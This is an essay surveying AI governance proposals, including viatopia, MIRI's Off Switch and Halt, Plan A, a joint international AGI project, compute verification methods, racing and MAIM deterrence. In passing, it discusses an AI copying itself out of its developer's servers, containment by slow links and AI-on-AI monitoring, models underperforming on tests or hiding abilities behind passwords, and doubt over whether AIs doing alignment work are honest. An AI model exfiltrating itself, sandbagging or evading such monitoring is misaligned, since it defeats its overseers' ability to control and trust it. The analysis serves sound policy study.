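
Cotton-Barratt describes a basin he calls good reflective governance, in which people think and decide well enough, from a good enough starting point, that they will eventually reach something great. He doesn't treat reflection as a separate phase.

His argument begins with a rough sketch of how good the future might be. He gives a reasonable probability both to futures of almost no value, such as extinction, and to great futures, which he expects to be about equally good, and a small probability to hellish futures. Most of the remaining futures are only slightly good or slightly bad compared with the great and hellish ones.

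He thinks a civilisation would have to make many decisions correctly to reach a great future, and that this would almost never happen by luck. As a hypothetical example, a civilisation facing 50 independent decisions, with an even chance of getting each one right, would get all 50 right about once in a million billion attempts. With a 99% chance on each decision, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Nearly all great futures would therefore result from a reliably good way of making decisions.

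Cotton-Barratt mostly accepts that good reasoning would lead people toward similar moral conclusions, but his argument depends only on a weaker claim, that people today have no particular reason to prefer one adequate way of deciding over another. He also thinks good reflective governance would last once it began, because people who decided well would take care to leave their successors at least as able to decide well.

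This argument doesn't require reflection to happen all at once or to end before action begins. New questions might keep arising far into the future, and some might matter only in one place. This removes much of the need for a worldwide freeze and a rule about when to lift it. A society could settle one question permanently when it was ready and keep thinking about others. Similarly, the newsletter reader who wrote about superintelligence wondered whether humanity should aim for a viatopia "all the way down", always treating its answers as provisional.

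The drawback of continuous reflection is that people would have no general protection against deciding too early. A long reflection would already ban dividing up the galaxies, for example, whereas under continuous reflection somebody would have to argue that that particular decision was premature, and might lose the argument.

A stable system of careful thinking could also have the wrong aims. Cotton-Barratt mentions a thoughtful "paperclipper", a powerful AI that cares only about making paperclips, and a reflective dictatorship that misses what is really valuable. Either might reason well about how to reach its goals without ever revising them. He worries more about leaving out an essential ingredient at the start than about putting in too many, because good reflection can discard what is unnecessary. But he allows that some ingredients could spoil the whole process. A rule against questioning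 the founders' values would be an example.

For now, Cotton-Barratt recommends encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action, along with tools that help people practise them. He also wants research into what good reflective governance requires, so that decision-makers are less likely to choose badly. This is reasonable advice for a slow transition. In a fast one, a few governments and companies might have to decide within a couple of years how much authority to give AI systems, and society would be unlikely to become more sincere in time. The research would then be more useful than the cultural change. The research would also have to establish how wide the basin is. Cotton-Barratt is inclined to think it is not extremely narrow, but he presents this as an intuition and admits that nobody understands the basin very well.

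### Viatopia and societal primary goods

MacAskill's viatopia has to be on track for a near-best future, which he defined in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2026 as one at least 90% as good as the best humanity could have. This standard is much higher than survival. On his view, a civilisation could abolish poverty and disease and still fall far short of it by spending most of its resources on things of little value.

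He derives the contents of a viatopia from an idea in the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. In Forethought's essay on viatopia, MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. He offers a provisional list:

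- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological ability;
- enough coordination to avoid war and other contests that leave people worse off overall;
- the ability to benefit from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

A society could have all of these and still head somewhere terrible, so he adds conditions that would help it steer:

- many different futures remain possible;
- people are able to reflect on their values and want to do so;
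- public debate works in such a way that better ideas win in the long run;
- decision-making procedures give people as much as possible of what they value;
- the whole arrangement is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

Rawls's idea applies imperfectly to societies. More wealth rarely harms a person, and anyone it does harm can give it away. More technological ability can easily harm a society, because it may include new weapons that one member can use against all the others. Coordination can help people avoid a war, but it can also help a majority oppress a minority. The goods on the first list are therefore beneficial only in the right combination, and MacAskill does not say how much of one a society should give up for another.

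MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, which lists his articles up to 24 April 2026, includes no later article with "viatopia" in its title, though he had by then published on related subjects such as world government and a global convention to manage very rapid AI progress. In the interview he emphasised questions more than his own answers, which he expects to change. He asked how widely people should share power, whether AI systems and future generations should have some of it, how early society should make its biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting, auction or another method.

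MacAskill firmly opposes concentrating power in very few hands. Some people who worry about existential risk want very few actors, perhaps only one, to control dangerous technology, since every additional actor might cause a disaster. MacAskill doesn't think this view is insane, but he expects any single ruler to have the wrong moral outlook, even after reflection. People who gain absolute power are often ruthless, and once they have it, few equals are left to challenge their ideas. Viatopia and existential security differ most clearly here, because a single, well-controlled authority might make the world very secure but leave it badly placed to reach a near-best future. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes the more general claim that locked-in values, institutions and distributions of power can matter greatly even without a catastrophe.

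His preference also depends on how he thinks a near-best future could come about. He rejects the view that removing obvious evils such as dictatorship and poverty would be enough, because it makes the problem too easy. If that view were right, almost any decent society would get there, and he concedes that viatopia would not be a very interesting idea. Another possibility is that most powerful people will come to share the right moral view and act on it. He is unsure how far people would agree after reflecting, and thinks the most likely failure is that they would accept the arguments and do nothing, as many people already do with arguments for giving to charity. This is also a serious difficulty for the long reflection, because ten thousand years of excellent debate would achieve little if nobody acted on the conclusions.

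MacAskill thinks the most promising route is compromise, in which a minority with good values trades with everyone else. This might work through what he and his colleagues call moral public goods, which people support for moral reasons but only weakly. For example, a million people might each prefer to keep a dollar rather than give it to a shared moral cause, but still vote for a law that took a dollar from everyone, because each would lose one dollar and the cause would gain a million. Without such a law, each person would be tempted to let the others pay. If technology allowed it, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the cause, so that nobody could ask them to contribute.

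Compromise therefore needs something stronger than goodwill, possibly a government that can enforce contributions. It also requires the minority to keep enough wealth and influence to have something to trade. A viatopia designed for compromise would protect minority holdings from the start. This protection matters less if everyone will eventually agree, so the design depends on how likely moral agreement is.

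### Who would choose it?

Another reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we". The reader wrote that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, it would have happened already. In the reader's view, most people are unwilling or unable to take part in one, and even thoughtful people cannot agree on anything important, so expecting a useful consensus is another kind of utopianism.

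MacAskill's best answer is that people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on its results. In the interview he accepted a comparison with the founders of a new country and praised the convention that drafted the United States Constitution. He recalled that about 40 people argued there for three months. The delegates made some rules permanent or nearly so, but those rules allowed free debate and later amendment. A constitution that gave one family absolute power would have been just as fixed and would have left the country far less room to develop.

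The example also supports the objection. The delegates reached agreement, but they included no women or enslaved people, and the Constitution they wrote prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808. People can agree on a procedure more easily when those who would object are absent. A procedure for the AI transition could have the same fault, especially if AI companies designed it. One newsletter reader was concerned that most visions of a good future with AI come from the heads of the leading companies.

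A commenter on another copy of the essay suggested relying on markets, which do not require people to share any vision. Governments would prevent monopolies, tax activities that harm others and redistribute income, and a good future would emerge from what people chose to buy and sell. Another commenter pointed out that, under the standard theorem, perfectly working markets ensure only that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That condition can hold in a world where one person owns nearly everything and billions are poor. A good outcome would therefore depend heavily on redistribution, which people disagree about at least as strongly as they disagree about philosophy.

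So the objection holds against any plan that begins with humanity forming a common view. It is weaker against a plan that begins with particular parties that already have to cooperate, such as the governments of countries that make advanced chips, because they can agree on a few limits without settling much else. But the more a viatopia depends on such a group, the less its members can claim to have kept the decision open for everybody.

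### What would show that a society is not a viatopia?

The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked MacAskill whether the idea was "slightly vacuous", since it amounts to recommending a position from which a good future is likely. MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought and not the most substantive idea, but insisted that it excludes some options. For example, it counts against building an AI that follows one moral theory and giving it control of the world, and against rushing to superintelligence to save lives sooner if rushing makes a permanent disaster more likely.

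A target state needs signs by which an observer could recognise it, but the definition of viatopia includes none, because nobody can observe the probability of a near-best future. Even the eventual outcome wouldn't show whether a society that missed such a future had been off track or just unlucky, since a society with a 70% chance of reaching one would still miss it 30% of the time. MacAskill also leaves open how high the probability must be for a society to count as on track.

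The two lists are easier to test. MacAskill doesn't propose any tests himself, but several of his conditions suggest observations that would count against them:

| Condition | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Very low catastrophic risk | Independent estimates of yearly risk stay level, or rise, for a decade |
| Many futures remain possible | One country takes permanent ownership of most resources in space |
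| People can reflect on their values | Most people rely on AI advisers that discourage them from changing their minds |
| Better ideas win in the long run | Critics of the official values lose their jobs or go to prison |
| Stable arrangements | One election or one coup could remove all the safeguards |

Many possible societies would fail at least one of these tests. The remaining conditions are harder to apply. "Material abundance" has no threshold, so it is unclear whether the world of 2026 already has it. Two other conditions are in tension. The arrangements that keep options open are not stable if a majority can abolish them, but making them impossible to abolish removes at least one option. MacAskill would presumably make them difficult but not impossible to change, as with a constitution, but he doesn't indicate how difficult.

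The lists can show that a society isn't a viatopia, but they don't help a strategist who must choose between two societies that fail in different ways. In one imaginary society, a council of AI systems has ended war and poverty and reduced the yearly risk of catastrophe to one in a million, but nobody can amend its charter or remove it. In another, eight rival powers hold free elections and argue about everything, and the yearly risk is 0.5%, or about 39% over a century. The first fails on steering and the second on safety, so neither is a viatopia, though the second could at least still try to reduce its risk.

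## States built on agreement between countries: halts, slowdowns and joint projects

Rival powers can sometimes reduce a shared danger by agreeing on limits, as the United States and Russia did for decades with nuclear weapons. Researchers have proposed several ways countries might do the same with AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, wants governments to be able to halt the most advanced AI work everywhere. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China slow that work down together. MacAskill, at Forethought, has sketched a project in which several governments build AGI jointly, and a brief convention at which countries would write rules for what comes next.

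### The Off Switch and Halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, distinguishes the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. The team uses "Off Switch" for the laws, institutions and equipment that a legitimate authority would need to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Using the Off Switch would begin a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium, possibly lasting decades, on developing or deploying frontier AI (the most capable systems of the time). The team thinks a Halt offers the best chance of avoiding human extinction but sees too little political will for one at present, so it asks governments to build the Off Switch first and keep the option of a Halt open.

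A government could agree to this without sharing MIRI's fears. Officials who doubt that AI will ever escape human control may still want a way to shut down a system that is helping terrorists design a pathogen. Much of the equipment and law would also take too long to create after an emergency began.

The team mentions the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as possible holders of the switch, but doesn't choose one. The choice matters because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a halt, while a switch controlled by the US would leave China depending on American restraint.

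Monitoring would concentrate on AI chips because few companies can make them, training an advanced system takes many thousands of them, and large collections are hard to hide. Governments could watch a data centre's electricity use or limit the connections between its chips. If something looked wrong, they could send inspectors or read the logs. The team lists about 400 open research questions, including how governments should respond to a violation.

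If an AI system had already caused an emergency, for example by copying itself out of its developer's computers, governments would deal with that first. They would then impose a pause of months or years while they built a more durable arrangement. If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could pause alone and use its lead to negotiate, and the sacrifice would show other countries that it was serious. With a small lead, it would need China to pause at the same time. A long-term moratorium would follow and last until researchers had robust solutions to the technical problems of making powerful AI safe.

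The same team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop advances in dangerous capabilities while leaving today's safe applications available. They accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

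Countries have made similar agreements before, banning biological weapons and, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, phasing out the substances that were destroying the ozone layer. The MIRI team admits the comparison is imperfect, because the technologies in such cases often offered only modest short-term benefits. AI will probably be extremely useful to companies and armies right up to the point where they would have to stop. The team considers winning over the main decision-makers the hardest part of the scheme.

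### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026, presents a plan in the form of a story. In it, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors offer it as a recommendation and do not predict that it will happen. They assume that American leaders make good choices throughout, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it pays. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

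1. In the late 2020s the United States proposes joint regulation of AI, and China accepts. Both governments fear that events are moving too fast, and China is behind, so an enforced tie suits it.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. These companies may now sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check that they do.
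3. The two countries find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
4. They move these chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors make sure that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Developing the equipment would take one or two years.
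5. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems in the whitesites, below a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and at the same rate. People everywhere can use the results.
6. In the mid-2030s, the two countries hold the ceiling at about the level of the greatest human experts and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
7. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give them final control over such things as nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make policy.

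Other countries join along the way as observers with little say. In return they get access to the systems, some of the data centres and a share of the wealth.

While AI capabilities are capped at human level, the plan relies more on containment than on trust. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. He allows about ten years for the alignment work, although a pause that began in the mid-2030s would leave closer to five before the handover.

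The plan also requires openness about research. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that centres training frontier systems would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers would stay private. This should speed up safety research and make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous practice or build a secret bias into a system. *Total research transparency would be nice*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports this part of the plan because it would help people learn what is dangerous and stop doing it.

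Plan A's greatest strength is that each side could keep to it while assuming that the other would cheat if it could. It also requires people to give up much less than a halt would. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in the scenario the world economy grows by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages a year. Growth that fast could start a new arms race, because an economy that grew by 150% a year would be about nine times as large after ten years as one that began at the same size and grew by 100%. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

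The timetable is a more immediate difficulty. If the AI Futures Project's own forecasts for 2027 are right, there is little time to develop the monitoring equipment, let alone negotiate an agreement. An industry-wide pause would have to come first, and it would rely on weaker checks.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the politics would go as the project hopes. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. The claim about China seems too strong, since a government that didn't believe in superintelligence might still want limits on AI for fear of cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The claim about takeovers is plausible. Inspectors could monitor a data centre whoever owned it, but a plan that relies on having many companies to keep power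 spread out would lose that protection if two governments owned them all.

Another critic, Séb Krier, complained that the plan leaves no room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that it leaves far more than the current race does, because companies would have time to gather evidence, outsiders could see it and governments could respond. This is a good answer for AI systems but a weaker one for the treaty itself, because two rivals who have spent years agreeing on terms will be reluctant to reopen them.

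### A joint project to build AGI

MacAskill proposes that a group of countries develop AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and countries essential to chip-making, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

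Members would agree to stop training frontier systems outside the project. Under the draft treaty, they could use more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train a model only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-member countries that obeyed the same limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused.

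The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

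The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix does not require the founders' consent, which is a more serious gap than it looks. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 67.5%, and could make every major decision by itself. MacAskill warns that many of his details are probably wrong, and this one would be easy to fix.

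He also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But if each founder could use the kill switches alone, any of them could threaten to shut the project down to get its way in an unrelated dispute.

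The strongest reason for such a project is that a developer with no close rivals could slow down at the most dangerous moments, while no single country would control the result. MacAskill thinks a pause of even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He would gladly accept earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. Anyone who thinks, as the MIRI team does, that alignment may take decades would consider this a terrible exchange, so the choice again depends mainly on how hard alignment is.

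The United States would have to want to join. MacAskill thinks it might, to share costs, attract talent and secure its supply of chips, and that the chip-making countries could threaten to withhold equipment if it refused. He expects American leaders to be much more interested if they believe an intelligence explosion is close, but thinks it more likely that they won't. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The project would eventually build superintelligence.

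### A convention before the intelligence explosion

In a second note, which Forethought released the same month, MacAskill proposes a plan that asks much less of governments. A panel of experts would decide when an intelligence explosion was about to begin, guided by benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Any other country that verifiably paused and did not try to steal model weights could send delegates. They would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police.

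The timing has several advantages. A declared threshold would turn a gradual change into an event that politicians and the public could respond to. By then more people would believe in the danger, and delegates would have better AI systems to advise them. A country with a lead of more than a month could pause without losing it.

The threshold has to come after the danger is obvious but before one country is too powerful for the others to influence. A commenter imagined two ways this could fail. A panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though no explosion was happening. Or everyone might wait for an event that never came while the risks of gradual progress built up. Researchers had trouble interpreting METR's study of Anthropic, which suggests that members of a panel could easily disagree.

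A month is also very short, given that the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 took nearly four months to design one country's government. MacAskill replies that a planned convention would encourage people to do most of the drafting beforehand, and that delegates could extend the pause. Enforcement is a harder problem, because the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice. MacAskill suggests that the treaties could require all further development to happen within an international project, which would make the convention a step toward his other proposal.

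### What inspectors can check

Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared data centres were doing what their owners claimed, and that there were no large undeclared ones. Researchers made progress on both in 2026, but mostly on components and designs. None of the work described here shows a full system operating between rival countries.

Training a large model draws a lot of power for a long time, so inspectors could start by monitoring electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this can reveal a large cluster of chips but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy work, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Finer measurements might make that distinction possible. The experiments in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary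 use and non-AI work, including cases where the researchers hid training inside work they had declared as serving users. These experiments used purpose-built sensors on one kind of chip, so they do not show whether the method would work in a hall full of different chips run by a government that wants to deceive its inspectors.

Another method records everything that goes into and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to do this without either side having to trust the other's processors. That would remove a serious obstacle between rivals, who would each suspect any processor the other supplied. Inspectors would still need to work out from the recording whether the computations had obeyed the rules. The method does not detect undeclared chips, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

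Satellites can help monitor very large data centres, which are hard to hide from above, though a few thousand chips in an ordinary building are easy to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as one of several independent checks, because companies' own publications are not enough.

Countries could also check remotely where AI chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes trusted servers that send a signal to a chip and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer, provided the reply really came from that chip. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export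 controls, though existing technology would allow it. The paper's best suggestion is to try such methods on exports now, which would be useful in itself and would show how well they work before a treaty depended on them.

Plan A's figure of 98.5% therefore deserves caution. It comes from modelling, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. If inspectors found 95% of the chips instead, more than three times as many would remain hidden.

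### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Controls on chips weaken as researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a hidden project has a fraction *h* of the computing power that a dangerous system would need today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of *f* every year. The project will have enough after ln(1/*h*)/ln(*f*) years. If *h* is 1.5% and the amount needed falls threefold each year, that is about 3.8 years. If it falls by a factor of only 1.5, that is about 10.4 years. These numbers are invented and the formula ignores any new chips the project might obtain, but the example shows how much the wait depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

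They try to limit that pace by relying mainly on more computing power to make AI more capable. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered this hopelessly inadequate, expecting researchers to discover a method that would produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as they have done with nuclear weapons, whereas requiring companies to publish their methods would do nearly the opposite.

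The project replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but it was open to such restrictions if they gained political support and someone could reduce that harm. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not save the agreement either. If Chinese officials worked in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, both governments would learn of the new method, and each could use it in secret.

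People disagree about how likely such a discovery is. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, and a participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thought that sudden leaps using far less computing power than frontier levels have been rare. This record is less reassuring than it seems, because it comes from human researchers, while Plan A would put millions or even billions of genius-level AIs to work. They would work on alignment, but some of what they learned might also make AI more efficient.

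Some versions of the plan depend less on suppressing ideas. One commenter would restrict the chip supply but let algorithms improve, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also includes a longer halt, "Plan S", which its authors call a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. A smaller stock of chips would leave less for a hidden project to use, but it would also give up much of the growth that makes Plan A attractive.

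### Who would hold the power?

An authority that can stop everyone else from building AI is powerful even if it builds none itself. The MIRI team answers that a switch created by treaty, with joint enforcement and the same rules for all members, is less likely to lead to tyranny than a halt imposed by one country after winning a race. That is probably right, but the comparison is with a bad alternative, and the team still rates the risk of harmful lock-in under its own plan as medium.

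Kokotajlo proposes spreading the technology itself, so that several companies in several countries reach similar levels and none pulls far ahead. The United States and China could still decide together how capable everyone's AI may be, and a government with no vote could do little if they used the agreement to keep other countries weak. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States any real influence. He also thinks the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it, so he wants the project's rules to expire.

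Plan A ends with a different concentration of power, because AI systems would have final authority over nuclear weapons. Alexander argues that by then the remaining dangers, such as war, coups and a collapse of the agreement, would come from people, and that an aligned system could refuse an order to launch missiles. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, people could not easily take that authority back. Governments could keep the rest of the plan and postpone this step while they had doubts.

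### How a halt would end

Agreements often end earlier than intended. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last major nuclear treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), its chance of lasting 12 years would be about 54%, and its chance of lasting 30 years about 21%. A halt that collapsed after 30 years would leave countries free to race again with much better chips and algorithms. Alexander cites this danger in arguing for doing the necessary work within a decade or two. Supporters of a longer halt can reply that a race delayed by 30 years might still go better than one held now, if safety researchers used the time well.

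Ending a halt deliberately requires a rule for when to do so. The MIRI team would resume development when experts had justified confidence that it would not cause a catastrophe, but it admits that researchers have not yet identified all the problems they must solve. It leaves most questions about what follows the halt for later, though it mentions the possibility of a single cautious project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Without a published test, cautious governments could always ask for more evidence, and impatient ones could claim that the condition had already been met. MacAskill's fixed deadline avoids that argument, but it could arrive before anyone knew how to proceed safely. Plan A's rising ceiling is better than either because it lets governments learn from each small step, at least until they reach systems they can no longer contain.

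A longer halt is worth having only if people use it to prepare better. One commenter on Plan A wanted to spend the time enhancing human intelligence, and compared building superintelligence today to making an irreversible decision while drunk. The project replied that most people would take at least two generations to adopt such technology, and that if only some did, they might race faster. The MIRI team expects that alignment may take decades of dedicated research. The AI Futures Project hopes to shorten this by giving the work to AI systems about as clever as the best humans. That will help only if people can tell whether those systems are doing the work honestly.

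## States built on national lead, deterrence or many developers

Governments may never agree on a halt or a joint project, and any agreement they reach may collapse. Some other arrangements need less cooperation to start. One country could build a commanding lead in AI, or rivals could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Companies could go on competing under light regulation, much as they do now. Or many developers could spread the technology widely while society strengthened its defences. People who favour these arrangements rarely want them to last forever, so it matters what each would turn into as well as what would keep it stable.

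In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team rated the main risks of a national lead, mutual sabotage and light regulation:

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These are the judgements of people who would prefer a halt, but they show how each arrangement reduces one danger and increases another. For example, a single government project could keep dangerous systems away from terrorists more easily than competing companies could, but it would be more likely to provoke a war.

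### One country or coalition ahead

In the "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to automate AI research and reach superintelligence first. It might nationalise AI companies, start its own laboratory or partner with industry, and it would try to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones. MIRI's team based the scenario on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2024 an official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

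Supporters of a national lead think that a race is inevitable and that an authoritarian government must not win it. A project with a comfortable lead could also slow down when its systems looked dangerous and still stay ahead. But it would have to know how long its lead was, which is hard to measure. A rival's developers can make a model underperform on tests or hide its abilities behind a password, and spies may already have copied the leader's best work.

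The lead is supposed to become a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough military superiority to impose terms on everyone else. MIRI's team thinks a country that got this far should use it to stabilise the world and give humanity time to reflect, without locking in authoritarian rule. It lists seven ways to fail before then:

- the lead proves too small;
- dangerous abilities leak to terrorists;
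- a war breaks out;
- progress stalls for lack of computing power or better methods;
- the systems are misaligned;
- superintelligence can't overcome other countries' nuclear weapons;
- leaders abuse their new power, or fear of abuse stops them from using it at all.

If each of these had an independent 10% chance of happening (an invented figure), the project would have about a 48% chance of avoiding all seven.

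The team suggests that the project could reduce the danger by aiming for one specific strategic ability, which might require less capable AI than superintelligence. The project could also stop racing and use its position to arrange a halt. A halt might be easier to arrange once one organisation controlled all the American work, but people who are racing have little time to notice that they ought to stop.

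### Whether a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Without these assumptions, states would have little reason to race, but if they are true, racing endangers the security it is meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for this.

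The race could start a war. If an American superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. China might not attack if it didn't understand the danger, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard when it uses so much electricity and so many chips. China might also hold off if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down. If China can steal the models, it will keep up, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to attack.

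Racing also makes it more likely that people will lose control of the system. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. That would leave little time to learn how to control a system that could defeat any army, including the army of the country that built it.

Even if the system stayed under control, a few people would gain enormous power at home, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to race in order to protect democracy. Officials or executives who could use the system to overpower China could also use it to overpower Congress and the courts. They would have built it quickly and secretly, so the public would have had little chance to set limits on its use.

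The argument about war most weakens the case for using a lead to slow down. A lead long enough to be useful for safety is also long enough to frighten a rival into attacking. Katzke and Futerman don't object to a country staying ahead in technology generally, though. They think outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but that seems doubtful, because companies train their most capable general systems for ordinary customers in the same kind of data centre that a military project would use.

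A state that distrusts its rival may still have reason to race. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If both outcomes are equally bad, it builds. The decision would change if inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10%, or if the dangers of war and tyranny at home, which the example leaves out, brought the United States' own risk from building one above 20%.

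Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Both sides like mutual restraint best, but neither wants to hold back alone. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

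This encouraging result depends heavily on the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, restraint would make sense only if *p* were above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. People who want America to win presumably think victory is worth much more than 2, so much of the disagreement is about what victory would be like.

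### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine broad plans for the AI transition in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. They think a larger American lead over China is less valuable in plans that try to preserve a balance of power. One such plan, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on the same attacks that make a race so dangerous. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think great powers are already in roughly this situation.

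It would work as a sequence:

1. A state uses spies and other intelligence to watch its rivals' AI projects, particularly for signs of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.
2. If it sees a project that threatens its survival, it warns the rival that it will intervene.
3. If the rival continues, it begins with limited sabotage, such as a cyberattack that ruins a training run. It can escalate to attacks on power supplies and eventually to missile strikes on data centres.

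If deterrence works, the rival stops when warned or never starts. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that the resemblance is limited. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would act before its rival finished building the dangerous system, so it could succeed even if nobody found out who was responsible. One of the objections Wildeford and Delaney had raised in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* was that attackers are difficult to identify.

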